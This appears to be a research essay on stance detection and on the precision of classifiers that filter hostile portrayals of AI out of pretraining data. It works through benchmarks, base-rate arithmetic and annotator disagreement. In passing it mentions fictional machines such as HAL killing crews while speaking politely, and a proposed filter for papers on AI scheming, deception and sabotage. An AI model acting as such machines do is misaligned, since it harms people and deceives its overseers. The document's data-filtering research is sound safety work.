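Stance differs from sentiment because it depends on the target. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, give the example of a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican line-up. The tweet praises Bush and never mentions Donald Trump, but if the target is Trump, the correct label is "against".

The stance label also depends on the target's wording. A tweet in favour of legal abortion is against "the pro-life movement". Similarly, an essay that calls for a ban on superintelligent AI is for regulation, against building superintelligence, and possibly neither for nor against today's chatbots.

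*Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a stance is a position someone takes in public, which may differ from their private opinion.

Stance detection resembles labelling hostile portrayals because both require judging how a text treats one subject, often from hints. Tone is an unreliable guide in both tasks. Stance detection also has ten years of published agreement figures and test scores.

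### Where the comparison fails

Stance detection identifies what an author thinks of AI, while the intent-based label depends on what the AI in the text does. A perfect stance detector would classify a novelist who loves computers as in favor of AI, even if the computer in the novel murders its crew.

Someone could try to treat the label as a question about the machine's stance instead of the author's, such as HAL 9000's stance towards the crew. Existing systems would probably be little help, because they were trained on text in which people state their opinions, whereas HAL speaks courteously even while killing crew members. Annotators have to judge the machine's stance from what it does and knows, because it may not be clear from what it says.

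Another difference is that Mohammad and colleagues told their annotators to label a tweet with someone else's stance if it echoed that person's view, for example in a quotation or a news story, without revealing its author's own. Applied to essays about AI, this rule would give the same label to an essay that only quotes a claim and one that endorses it. A program trained on such labels might mark a neutral report of an anti-AI protest as "against AI".

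Bhattacharya and colleagues found 28 uses of the word "stance" across 19 studies in several disciplines. Some refer to how certain a speaker is, but stance detection research mostly studies approval and disapproval. Its results therefore apply most directly to the separate field that records whether an author approves of an AI's behaviour. They have little bearing on the belief field and apply to the hostility label only by analogy.

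### The founding benchmark

SemEval is a series of competitions in which teams test language software on shared data. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes the first one on stance in tweets. The organisers collected tweets ending in hashtags related to five targets: atheism, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, the legalisation of abortion, and the claim that climate change is a real concern. They deleted those hashtags and had at least eight paid workers label each tweet.

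The organisers report agreement of 73.1%, which is the share of annotators who chose the most popular answer for each tweet, averaged over all tweets. This overstates how often annotators agreed with each other. If six of eight people choose "against" and two choose "neither", the measure gives 75%, but only 16 of the 28 possible pairs of annotators agree, or 57%. The organisers then set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed, which raised the figure to 81.85%. The competition used only the remaining tweets, so systems were not tested on the ones that most divided annotators.

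The official score, here out of 100, averages the F1 for "for" and the F1 for "against".

| Method | Five targets pooled | Average of separate scores | Opinion about the target | Opinion about something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the target's most common answer | 65.2 | 40.1 | 71.3 | 41.3 |
| Competition winner | 67.8 | 56.0 | 72.5 | 44.5 |
| Organisers' simple classifier | 69.0 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 43.2 |

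The method in the top row ignores the tweet's text. It labels every tweet about climate change "for" and every other tweet "against", yet its pooled score is within three points of the winner's. When each target is scored separately, its average drops to 40.1, while the winner's is 56.0. The winner had therefore learned something about stance, but the pooled score hardly reflects this. A detector of hostile portrayals could also get a good score by judging texts on topic alone, for example by flagging everything about killer robots.

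The winner's score fell from 72.5 to 44.5 on tweets that expressed an opinion about something other than the target, as in the Jeb Bush example. These tweets made up about 27% of those that annotators labelled "against". Writing about AI is often similar, since many writers criticise a company or a regulator and leave readers to infer the writer's view of the technology.

Even openly partisan vocabulary was a weak signal. The organisers collected some tweets through hashtags they expected only one side to use, then deleted those hashtags. In 555 test tweets of this kind, the deleted hashtag matched the annotators' label 68.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some mismatches are unavoidable, because deleting a hashtag can remove the only evidence of the author's view. Still, most blocklist terms are much weaker evidence about a document than a campaign hashtag is.

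### Unseen targets

A target is *unseen* if the classifier had no labelled examples of it in training. To test classifiers on an unseen target, the organisers added 707 tweets about Donald Trump and gave the teams no labelled tweets about him. The best score was 56.28.

Even that figure overstates how well the systems handled an unseen target. The three highest-scoring teams used rules based on keywords, hashtags or sentiment to make their own labels for tweets about Trump, and the fourth team scored only 42.02. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) points out that Trump was no longer really an unseen target for the two best systems.

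A classifier for hostile portrayals will face the same problem. Its target is always AI, but it will have to classify texts about chatbots released after it was trained and machines from novels its annotators never read. Having learned that "Skynet" signals a hostile portrayal won't help it classify a story about an unfamiliar murderous machine.

Newer systems do better on many datasets, but not consistently. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists macro-F1 scores from 36.5% to 89.5%. The datasets differ in language, subject and method, so the list isn't a ranking. But the same model, GPT-4, scores 89.5% on English tweets about climate misinformation and 53.1% on Basque and Spanish tweets about vaccines. Scores on news datasets range from 45.7% to 85.4%. A developer who used one of these scores to estimate accuracy on text about AI could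 be wrong by 40 points.

Pangtey and colleagues report that classifiers trained on labelled examples often do worse on targets that those examples don't cover. Large generative models need fewer examples, but still have difficulty with sarcasm and implied opinions. One recent method for news articles classifies the stance of the headline, opening, quotations and conclusion separately, then combines the results. It might suit long documents about AI, because it separates a villain's quoted words from the author's view.

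### Learning the tone or the outlet instead

Mohammad and colleagues also had people label the sentiment of the tweets. Annotators found this easier than labelling stance, with 85.6% agreement on the same generous measure. The team then calculated how well a program could detect stance using only the correct sentiment of each tweet. For each target, they matched positive sentiment to whichever side gave the better score.

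This imaginary program scored 57.2 on the pooled tweets, below the 65.2 for always giving the most common answer. Its average over the separate targets was 53.1, well above the constant answer's 40.1, so tone carries some information, but how much depends on the subject. Tone alone scored 65.8 on atheism but 41.3 on abortion, where the constant answer scored 40.3. A classifier that had learned only tone could therefore do well in a test on one subject and be nearly useless on another.

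Piper and Pearman compared news coverage of AI in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Their search of 12 English-language outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles, many of which mentioned AI only in passing or were about Air India. They tried four ways of using GPT-4o to pick out the relevant articles, such as counting mentions or asking whether AI was the main character. Having it list an article's three central topics and checking whether AI was among them worked best.

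That filter reached an F1 of 0.85 on 100 articles the researchers had labelled by hand. They also used those articles to choose the filter, so the figure is probably a little high. Deciding whether an article is about AI is much easier than deciding whether it portrays AI as hostile, but GPT-4o still made a fair number of mistakes.

The full collection has 12,924 articles: 8,924 that passed the filter and 4,000 rejected ones for comparison. The researchers estimate that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of the others. In the other regions, the figures were 13% to 15% for AI and 15% to 25% for the rest. North American newspapers were more negative in general, and if anything less negative about AI than about other subjects. Some rejected articles were probably about AI, but including them in the comparison group would shrink the difference between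 the groups rather than create it.

North American articles about AI were also more likely to draw a cautionary moral, by 15.1 percentage points. Adjusting for sentiment reduced the gap to 5.0 points, so about two thirds of the extra caution was associated with a negative tone. The adjustment may remove too much, because a real harm is a good reason for an article to be both negative and cautionary, and because the same language models labelled both the sentiment and the moral.

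Suppose a team trains a classifier to find articles critical of AI, using 500 articles from a gloomy newspaper and 500 from a cheerful one. Annotators label 400 of the gloomy paper's articles critical and 100 of the cheerful paper's. A classifier that only recognises each paper's house style, and labels everything in the gloomy paper critical and everything in the cheerful one uncritical, will be right 800 times out of 1,000. It will do just as well on a random held-back sample, because those articles come from the same two papers. But it can't distinguish critical from uncritical articles within either paper, and it has no basis for labelling articles from a third.

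To catch this, the team should keep some outlets entirely out of training and report scores within each outlet. Developers of a hostility classifier should do the same with forums, publishers and kinds of text. Many of the hostile examples that Tice and colleagues collected came from LessWrong or AI safety papers, and a classifier trained on similar examples might mostly learn to recognise LessWrong.

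### A language model beside two people

Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage*, collected 246,229 articles about the war in Ukraine from 11 outlets in five countries. They used Phi-4, a fairly small language model, to label the stance of sentences towards people, places and organisations, using the surrounding text as context. Two people labelled 150 examples as a check.

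The two people agreed on 86% of the items, with a kappa of 0.77. Phi-4 agreed with one person on 73% and with the other on 70%, for kappas of 0.62 and 0.58. It disagreed with each of them about twice as often as they disagreed with each other. A stronger model would probably come closer, but labelling billions of documents is expensive, which gives developers a reason to use small models.

Mohanty and colleagues consider the labels reliable enough for studying trends, and suggest human review for nuanced, high-stakes work. Phi-4's reported confidence was a poor guide to which cases need that review. When the model sorted articles by theme, its confidence averaged 0.91, compared with 0.80 for the human experts, and correlated only weakly with theirs.

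### Why good averages can hide bad labels

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 articles portray AI as hostile, and a classifier misses 60 of them and wrongly flags 60 others. It still flags 300 articles, the correct total, because the two kinds of error cancel out. But 120 articles have the wrong label, and one in five flagged articles doesn't portray AI as hostile. A developer who deletes the flagged articles will lose 60 harmless ones and keep 60 hostile ones.

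*LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) concerns a disagreement among cognitive scientists. Some think the brain really performs Bayesian calculations (a way of updating beliefs with evidence), while others treat the mathematics as a useful tool. Authors rarely say outright which they believe. Three language models read 6,858 quotations from 210 articles and placed each on a seven-band scale.

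| What the researchers compared | Agreement among the models |
|---|---|
| All quotations | alpha 0.762 |
| The 859 quotations in the ambiguous middle bands | alpha 0.16 |
| Overall positions of the 210 articles | correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 |

Each article supplied about 33 quotations, so scores that were too high for some and too low for others largely cancelled out in the article's overall position. The sharp drop in alpha on borderline texts is partly mechanical, since alpha tends to fall when the texts are all similar. But a developer most needs accurate labels on those texts.

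Models can make different decisions even when their scores have a correlation of 0.97. Correlation is unaffected by constant differences, and on a 100-point scale Claude and Gemini scored quotations more than four points lower than GPT-5.1 on average. With the same cut-off, the models would flag different numbers of articles. Kendall's tau in the study was 0.75 to 0.81, which means that any two of the models also ranked roughly one pair of articles in ten in opposite orders.

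An article's average can also misrepresent what is in it. Nearly 60% of the articles contained quotations from at least four of the seven bands. A long report on AI could likewise have a harmless average but still contain one chapter in which a machine plots against its operators.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show in *Framing the Narrative* how much a yes-or-no decision can depend on who makes it. They asked ten language models political questions and had three models score each written answer from 1 to 5 according to which side it took. Three of the researchers scored 200 of the answers as a check.

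| Average over pairs | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Exactly the same score | 54.5% | 64.8% |
| Same category (for, neutral or against) | 75.9% | 78.7% |

By these figures, the model judges agreed with one another about as well as people did. But two people whose scores correlate at 0.77 still categorize about one answer in four differently.

The team tested whether loaded wording, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants", changed the answers. The average effect was almost the same whichever judge they used, typically within 0.09 points of the combined result. The judges differed more on how often the wording moved an answer to the other side of neutral. For the seven open-weight models, the figure was 7.8% of pairs with one judge and 20.5% with another. A decision to delete a document is much more like this count than like the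 average, because it depends on which side of a line each text falls.

Averaging also does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. If a classifier consistently rates North American newspapers as more hostile than they are, a larger sample will make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

### Why agreement among models isn't accuracy

Suppose two models each label 100 documents as hostile or not, and each gets 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on about 68 documents, 64 that both get right and 4 that both get wrong. If they make the same 20 mistakes, they agree on all 100 and look far more reliable, even though they are no more accurate.

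Language models are likely to share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. Kucuk and colleagues warn that their three models are not three independent experts. The researchers had reference labels from only one human expert, so they couldn't check whether people would have done better on the ambiguous quotations.

Their search for better instructions also shows that agreement can rise for bad reasons. One early version scored 0.81 on their combined measure of agreement, but the models had given 99% of quotations the exact midpoint of a band instead of using the finer scale. Other early instructions named the most common band as the default and hinted at how often each band should occur. Removing those hints lowered the score by about 0.04. A person found both flaws by reading the output. An automatic search for higher agreement would have kept them, since both raised the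 score.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues have better evidence of accuracy, because they compared the judges with people directly. The judges' combined score fell in the same category as the combined human score for 80.5% of 200 answers. All 200 came from open-weight models, and nobody checked the judges' scores for closed models' answers against people's. Pairs of judges also agreed less on those answers, choosing the same category 40% to 58% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% for open-weight models' answers. Similarly, a developer who validated a hostility classifier on news might not know how accurate it is on fiction.

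People therefore need to label a random sample of the documents, including some on which every model agrees. Reviewing only the disagreements would take less work, but it would miss the mistakes that all the models share. For example, three models might all fail to flag a novel in which a ship's computer lets the crew suffocate, because the computer is polite throughout.

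## What precision is achievable across a web-sized corpus

A classifier can match careful annotators on a test sample and still be wrong about most of the documents it flags on the web, where hostile portrayals of AI are much rarer.

### The arithmetic

Precision depends on the prevalence *p*, the recall *R* and the false positive rate *f*. A share *pR* of all documents deserves the label and gets it. A share (1 − *p*)*f* gets it by mistake. So:

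precision = pR ÷ (pR + (1 − p)f)

If 0.5% of a million documents are hostile portrayals, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 4,500 of the 5,000 hostile documents and 9,950 of the other 995,000. Its precision is 4,500 ÷ 14,450, or about 31%. If half of the documents were hostile, the same classifier's precision would be about 99%.

To reach 90% precision, the classifier could wrongly flag only 500 documents, a false positive rate of about 0.05%, or one in every 2,000 non-hostile documents. Even perfect recall would raise precision only from 31% to 33%.

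The next table gives the precision of a classifier with 90% recall.

| Prevalence | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 65% | 95% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 31% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% | 64% |

The effect appears in Reddit data from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The team looked for toxic posts, meaning posts rude enough to drive people out of a discussion, in forums devoted to the fight over AI and in general forums about AI. Three researchers labelled a sample from each kind of forum, and the team compared these labels with those of GPT-5.4-mini, the best detector they tried. The figures below follow from the error counts in the paper's appendix.

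| | Forums about the fight over AI | General AI forums |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 382 | 384 |
| Toxic, according to people | 105 (27%) | 7 (2%) |
| Flagged by the detector | 108 | 12 |
| Flagged correctly | 83 | 5 |
| False positive rate | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Precision | 77% | 42% |

In the general forums the detector wrongly flagged harmless posts only about a fifth as often as in the angrier ones, but its precision was still much lower, at 42%. That figure is very rough because it is based on only 12 flags, and the true precision could be anywhere from 15% to 72%. The false positive rate didn't carry over between the forums, so putting the 9.0% from the angrier forums into the formula would have predicted a precision of 14% for the general ones.

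### Guessing the prevalence

No published count of hostile AI portrayals in a training corpus seems to exist, so the prevalences above are assumptions. The estimated precision of the blocklist that Tice and colleagues used depends heavily on them. If a filter has perfect recall, its precision is the prevalence divided by the share of data it flags. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, so with perfect recall its precision would be about 11% if 1% of the data deserved the label, and about 1% if 0.1% did.

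Their filtered corpus kept 453.5 billion of 500 billion tokens, so the 9.30% is a share of tokens, and prevalence should be measured the same way. If hostile portrayals made up 1% of tokens, the team would have removed 5 billion tokens of them and 41.5 billion tokens of other writing. The team wanted to remove that other writing too, but a developer who used the list to remove only hostile portrayals would also lose those 41.5 billion tokens.

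Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) report in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets. Mendu and colleagues put toxic pages of every kind at 2.1% to 4.1% of large web corpora. Hostile portrayal of AI is a much narrower subject than toxicity, so its share should be well below both figures.

In the *New York Times*, about 3% of the paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots discussed loss of control over AI. If 2% to 4% of web documents are about AI, and 3% of those portray it as hostile, they make up roughly 0.06% to 0.12% of the corpus. Creative writing made up 5.4% of one corpus after quality filtering, and if 1% of such pieces have a hostile machine as a main theme, fiction adds another 0.05%. Two of these inputs are guesses, so 0.1% to 0.5% seems a fair range for the intent-based label. The broad label might fit half of all writing about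 AI, or 1% to 2% of documents.

### From a word list to a classifier

A large language model could in principle read every document in a corpus and judge it. The corpus that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered had about 410 million documents, and they wanted to keep the cost of filtering to a small fraction of the cost of training. Their aim was to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They worked in four steps, which have become fairly standard:

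1. A word list screens everything. The team had the language model Llama 3.3 70B pick out specialised terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics, and ended up with 6,178 terms. Any document with at least two of them, 8.42% of the corpus, went on to the classifier. The rest went straight into the training data.
2. A large model labels a sample. Llama judged about 75,000 web documents that the word list had caught. The team added these to papers that experts had already sorted.
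3. Engineers train a small classifier on those labels. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT, which reads a long document in pieces. It flags the whole document if any one piece scores above the threshold.
4. Someone picks the threshold. At 0.5, the classifier flagged 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of those for the last stage of training. For its main experiments the team preferred to remove too much, and set a threshold of about 0.01 for the last stage, which flagged roughly 5%.

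Applied to the whole corpus, the pipeline used computing power equal to 0.83% of what training the model took.

A word list followed by a classifier can reach a false positive rate that would be very hard to reach in one stage, because the rates multiply. If the word list lets through 9% of the documents that don't deserve the label, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.6% of those, the overall rate is 0.09 × 0.006, or about 0.05%. Recall multiplies too, so if the word list catches 98% of the documents that do deserve the label and the classifier catches 92% of those, together they catch about 90%. But the word list removes the easy documents. A classifier for hostile portrayals of AI would be left with safety papers, film reviews and columns about hiring software, and a 0.6% false positive rate is hard to achieve on those.

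### What real filters score

O'Brien and colleagues' word list had 98% recall and 44% precision on a test set in which 36% of the documents were on the unwanted topic. Its precision on the web must be far lower. The word list flagged 8.42% of the corpus. If the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 was right about every document, 0.94% of the corpus should have been removed, so the word list's precision was 11%.

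Enriched test sets like this one are common. Garg and colleagues explain that a random sample of tweets contains so few toxic ones that researchers search for them by keyword or user name. This makes the labels correlate with the search terms, so a classifier may learn those terms.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built filters for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, had an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94 and used little enough compute to run on the entire corpus.

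These are excellent scores, but language models wrote the test documents, answering ordinary science questions for the harmless ones and questions from a weapons-related exam for the harmful ones. When the team filtered real data with the small model and then with Sonnet, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. Filtering with the small model alone worked better, lowering accuracy on the weapons exam from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

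Even a classifier that really scored 0.94 could be imprecise on the web. If it had 94% precision and 94% recall on a test set that was half positive, its false positive rate would be 6%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, its precision would then be about 7%.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filters for educational quality instead pick out pages to keep. The company Hugging Face selected its FineWeb-Edu collection with the best known of these filters, which was trained on Llama 3's ratings of how educational a page is.

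| Filter | Target | Score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, small model | Weapons information | F1 0.94 | Synthetic test documents |
| Rathi and Radford, document classifier | Medicine | F1 0.94 | Held-out test documents |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational pages | F1 0.82 | Llama 3's ratings |
| Mendu and colleagues, GPT-4 Omni | Toxic web pages | Precision 87%, recall 79% | Two experts |
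| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini | Toxic posts about AI | Precision 73%, recall 79% | Three researchers |

Scores are highest for the first two targets, medicine and virology, which are subjects with vocabularies of their own. "Phlebovirus" rarely appears in text on other subjects, whereas many of the words that describe a hostile machine, such as "goals" and "control", are common in all kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues also started with 24,453 papers that specialists had already sorted, and nobody has a similar collection for hostile AI.

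Educational value is closer to a matter of degree, which probably explains the lower score. Mistakes do less harm in a filter that keeps the best pages, though, because the web has plenty of decent pages to replace the ones it wrongly rejects. Toxicity is the closest match to hostile portrayal because it too depends on how a writer uses the words. Of the 32 harmless posts that GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged, 13 were harsh criticism of AI products or companies, 7 were jokes, satire, quotations or remarks about the writer, and 3 were reports of harassment by the other side. Ten of the 24 toxic posts it missed used sarcasm or mild derision.

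Chen and colleagues suggest a related filter for future work. It would remove research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to scheme, deceive or sabotage, and documents that encourage such behaviour. The research papers should be easier to find than hostile portrayals in general because their subject has its own vocabulary. However, the filter would also delete the papers that safety researchers use most.

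### What disagreement does to a precision figure

These scores all depend on whose labels count as correct. Ana and Ben, the two imaginary annotators, each marked 200 of 10,000 documents as hostile and agreed on 100. A program that copied Ana perfectly would have 100% precision against her labels and 50% against Ben's. Better engineering would not raise the second figure, because Ben rejects half of the documents Ana marks.

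Disagreement between annotators also makes it hard to show that a classifier has a low false positive rate. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each marked 0.5% of the documents and agreed on half of those. A classifier that copied Ana's labels exactly would have a false positive rate of 0.25% when measured against Ben's, five times the 0.05% needed for 90% precision. A team has to settle the disputed documents before it can demonstrate a rate that low.

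Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, use simulations to argue that a classifier can beat the agreement between annotators. For example, if two annotators follow the same rule but each slip at random on 10% of documents, they agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A classifier that had learned the rule would agree with each of them 90% of the time, so their slips don't cap its performance at 82%. Real differences of opinion do limit a classifier, because a document must be either kept in the corpus or removed, and one of the two people will think that decision is wrong.

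*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for separating people's stable opinions from noise in their ratings. Its main dataset has 1.8 million online comments, each rated for toxicity by between four and ten people. Some people saw the same comment twice, and the method uses how often they contradicted themselves to estimate how many ratings are slips or passing moods. It then removes that share to estimate people's stable opinions. For example, if six of ten people call a comment toxic, the method estimates that 54% of the ratings are stable opinions that it is toxic, 28% are stable opinions that it isn't, and 18% are noise. Classifiers are then scored against the individual opinions instead of the majority vote.

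The team applied this to an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's answer, which has 100% precision and recall by the usual method. Measured against stable individual opinions, its precision was 77.4% and its recall 49.4%. About half of the opinions that a comment was toxic were therefore about comments the majority had judged not toxic. Without the correction for noise, the figures would have been 71.0% and 41.3%, so most of the shortfall was real disagreement.

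A real toxicity model did as badly. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 0.973 to 0.726, where guessing would give 0.5. The imaginary classifier was still 99.7% accurate at deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses, a task with clear answers.

The correction is an estimate, and on comments that some people had rated at least three times, it closed only about a quarter of the gap between the ordinary accuracy figure and the one based on people's usual answers. The toxicity figures also probably understate what is achievable for a label with a detailed guideline, because the raters gave their own view of what is toxic, and detailed rules greatly raised agreement on hate speech. Still, if positive agreement is about 66% even with the revised guideline, a classifier as good as a trained annotator would have a measured precision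 of about 66% when a second annotator checked its flags.

### The cost of checking

A team can be 95% confident that its classifier's false positive rate is below 0.05% if it labels about 6,000 randomly chosen harmless documents and finds that the classifier flagged none of them. If the rate were exactly 0.05%, the chance of finding no false flags in *n* harmless documents would be 0.9995ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 6,000. If the team finds one false flag, it needs about 9,500 documents, and if it finds two, about 12,600.

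A classifier with a true error rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the maximum allowed, would still fail this test 45% of the time by making at least one mistake in 6,000 documents. At two minutes a document, labelling 6,000 documents takes one person 200 hours. That costs little compared with a training run, but it is more time than most published annotation projects have spent on a single label.

Measuring the false positive rate directly takes much more work than running the classifier over the corpus first and checking a random sample of what it flags. Four hundred flagged documents are enough to estimate precision to within about 5 percentage points. The team can then work out the false positive rate from the precision and the share of documents flagged.

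Recall takes the most reading to estimate, because the missed documents are scattered among all those the classifier didn't flag. If prevalence is 0.5% and recall is 90%, only about one unflagged document in 2,000 is hostile, so someone who read 10,000 unflagged documents would expect to find five. With so small a count, the true recall could be anywhere from about 79% to 97%.

Zhang and colleagues' study shows why it is important to check the posts that a keyword search doesn't match. They searched 931,640 posts with 62 keyword patterns to find people discussing actions against AI, such as poisoning its training data. The search returned 23,913 posts, and GPT-5.4-mini judged that 3,312 of them (13.9%) described an action. The team then had the model read 2,000 random unmatched posts, and 31 of those described one too. That rate implies about 14,000 such posts among all those the keywords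 didn't match, so the keywords had found only about a fifth of the total.

The search found nearly every post about well-known tools for disguising images, but hardly any about actions that involved no named tool. A word list for hostile AI would probably also miss most portrayals of machines that have no familiar name.

Teams can make the work easier by reading more of the unflagged documents that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to match the corpus. They also need a random sample, because the classifier may give very low scores to the kinds of story it doesn't recognise.

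### Estimates for a narrow and a broad label

The next table uses these figures to estimate the precision of a two-stage filter for hostile portrayals. It assumes that the word list flags 9.3% of the corpus and misses no hostile portrayals, and that the classifier then catches 75% of them, about what GPT-5.4-mini managed on toxic posts. The last three columns assume that the classifier wrongly flags 9%, 2% or 0.5% of the other documents it sees. The first two rates are roughly GPT-5.4-mini's in the two kinds of forum, and the third is only hoped for.

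| Label | Assumed prevalence | 9% wrongly flagged | 2% wrongly flagged | 0.5% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-based | 0.1% | 8% | 29% | 62% |
| Intent-based | 0.5% | 32% | 68% | 89% |
| Broad | 1% | 50% | 82% | 95% |
| Broad | 2% | 70% | 91% | 98% |

For the intent-based label, precision of 30% to 70% seems realistic with a good guideline and a small classifier. The assumption that the word list misses nothing is optimistic, so recall would be below 75% and precision would also be slightly lower.

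The broad label looks better in every column, but mostly because it applies to more documents. Annotators will probably also disagree more about what counts as dangerous than about whether a machine knowingly hurt someone, so the left-hand columns are more likely to apply to the broad label.

A correct flag under the broad label may be useless to the developer. In the third row, with 2% wrongly flagged, the filter flags about 0.92% of the corpus, and 82% of that fits the broad label. If intent-based portrayals make up 0.1% of the corpus and the filter catches three quarters of them, they are only 8% of what it flags. Most of the rest would be articles about deepfakes, job losses and biased software.

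A stronger model could reread whatever the small classifier flags. O'Brien and colleagues note that extra stages can raise precision, and if the classifier flags 1% of a corpus, that is little enough text for a frontier model to read. A second reading by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not help in Chen and colleagues' filter, but today's frontier models are far better readers. I would still want to see such a stage tested on real web pages before trusting it, and it can't settle cases where careful people disagree.

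### Whether low precision matters

Some developers will argue that imprecision matters little because an imprecise filter can still work. Decent evidence supports this, even for filters that delete documents. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed every document that the word list caught, and the model's average score on four general benchmarks fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. Rathi and Radford found that poor labels made filtering less effective, but that lowering the threshold largely made up for this in models trained with enough computing power. The lower threshold raised recall but flagged more harmless text.

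Mistaken deletions do the most damage when they are concentrated in one subject. In the first example, with a million documents and 31% precision, the developer deletes about two harmless documents for every hostile one, or 1% of the harmless documents. Nobody would notice that loss if it were spread evenly across subjects. But if the corpus has 10,000 documents about AI safety and half of the 9,950 mistakes fall on them, the corpus loses about half of that literature, and general benchmarks wouldn't show it.

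Deleting passages instead of documents would limit the damage. Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens suppressed medical knowledge as well as removing whole documents did, and the model kept more of its biology knowledge. Token filtering was also far more effective in their largest model, which did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. But medical terms are easier to locate than hostile portrayals. No word in "The computer closed the hatch" is hostile, and the sentence is hostile only if an earlier page mentioned a sailor outside.

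Low precision does less damage to tagging. In the same example, 31% of the tagged documents are hostile portrayals, against 0.05% of the untagged ones. A model could learn a lot from that roughly 600-fold difference, but what it learns depends on the other 69% of tagged documents. If they are a random mixture, they mostly weaken the tag's link to hostility, but if they are mostly safety papers, the model learns that the tag means "writing about AI risk".

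Chen and colleagues also object that a model trained on tagged text still learns the harmful material, and that a determined user may be able to extract it. This objection is serious for information about weapons but less so for hostile portrayals of AI, because most developers don't mind if a model can describe the plot of *2001* as long as it doesn't act like HAL.

Low precision is also a problem for developers who try to outweigh hostile text by repeating existing favourable documents, though not for those who add synthetic ones. Tice and colleagues found that natural examples of well-behaved AI are rare, so a classifier that looks for them can easily select more wrong documents than right ones. With a prevalence of 0.05%, a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, four in five of the chosen documents would be wrong, and the developer would train on each of them several times.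 Recall hardly matters for this use, however, so the developer can set a very strict threshold, have people read the documents that pass it, and repeat only those they approve.

Correcting a prevalence estimate for classifier errors works well when the label is common, but when it is rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate changes the estimate greatly. Suppose a classifier with 90% recall flags 1.445% of a corpus. If its false positive rate is 1%, then 0.5% of the documents are hostile portrayals, but if the rate is 1.2%, only 0.28% are. Telling those two rates apart takes tens of thousands of labelled documents, and with that many labels a team could estimate prevalence directly by counting the hostile portrayals.
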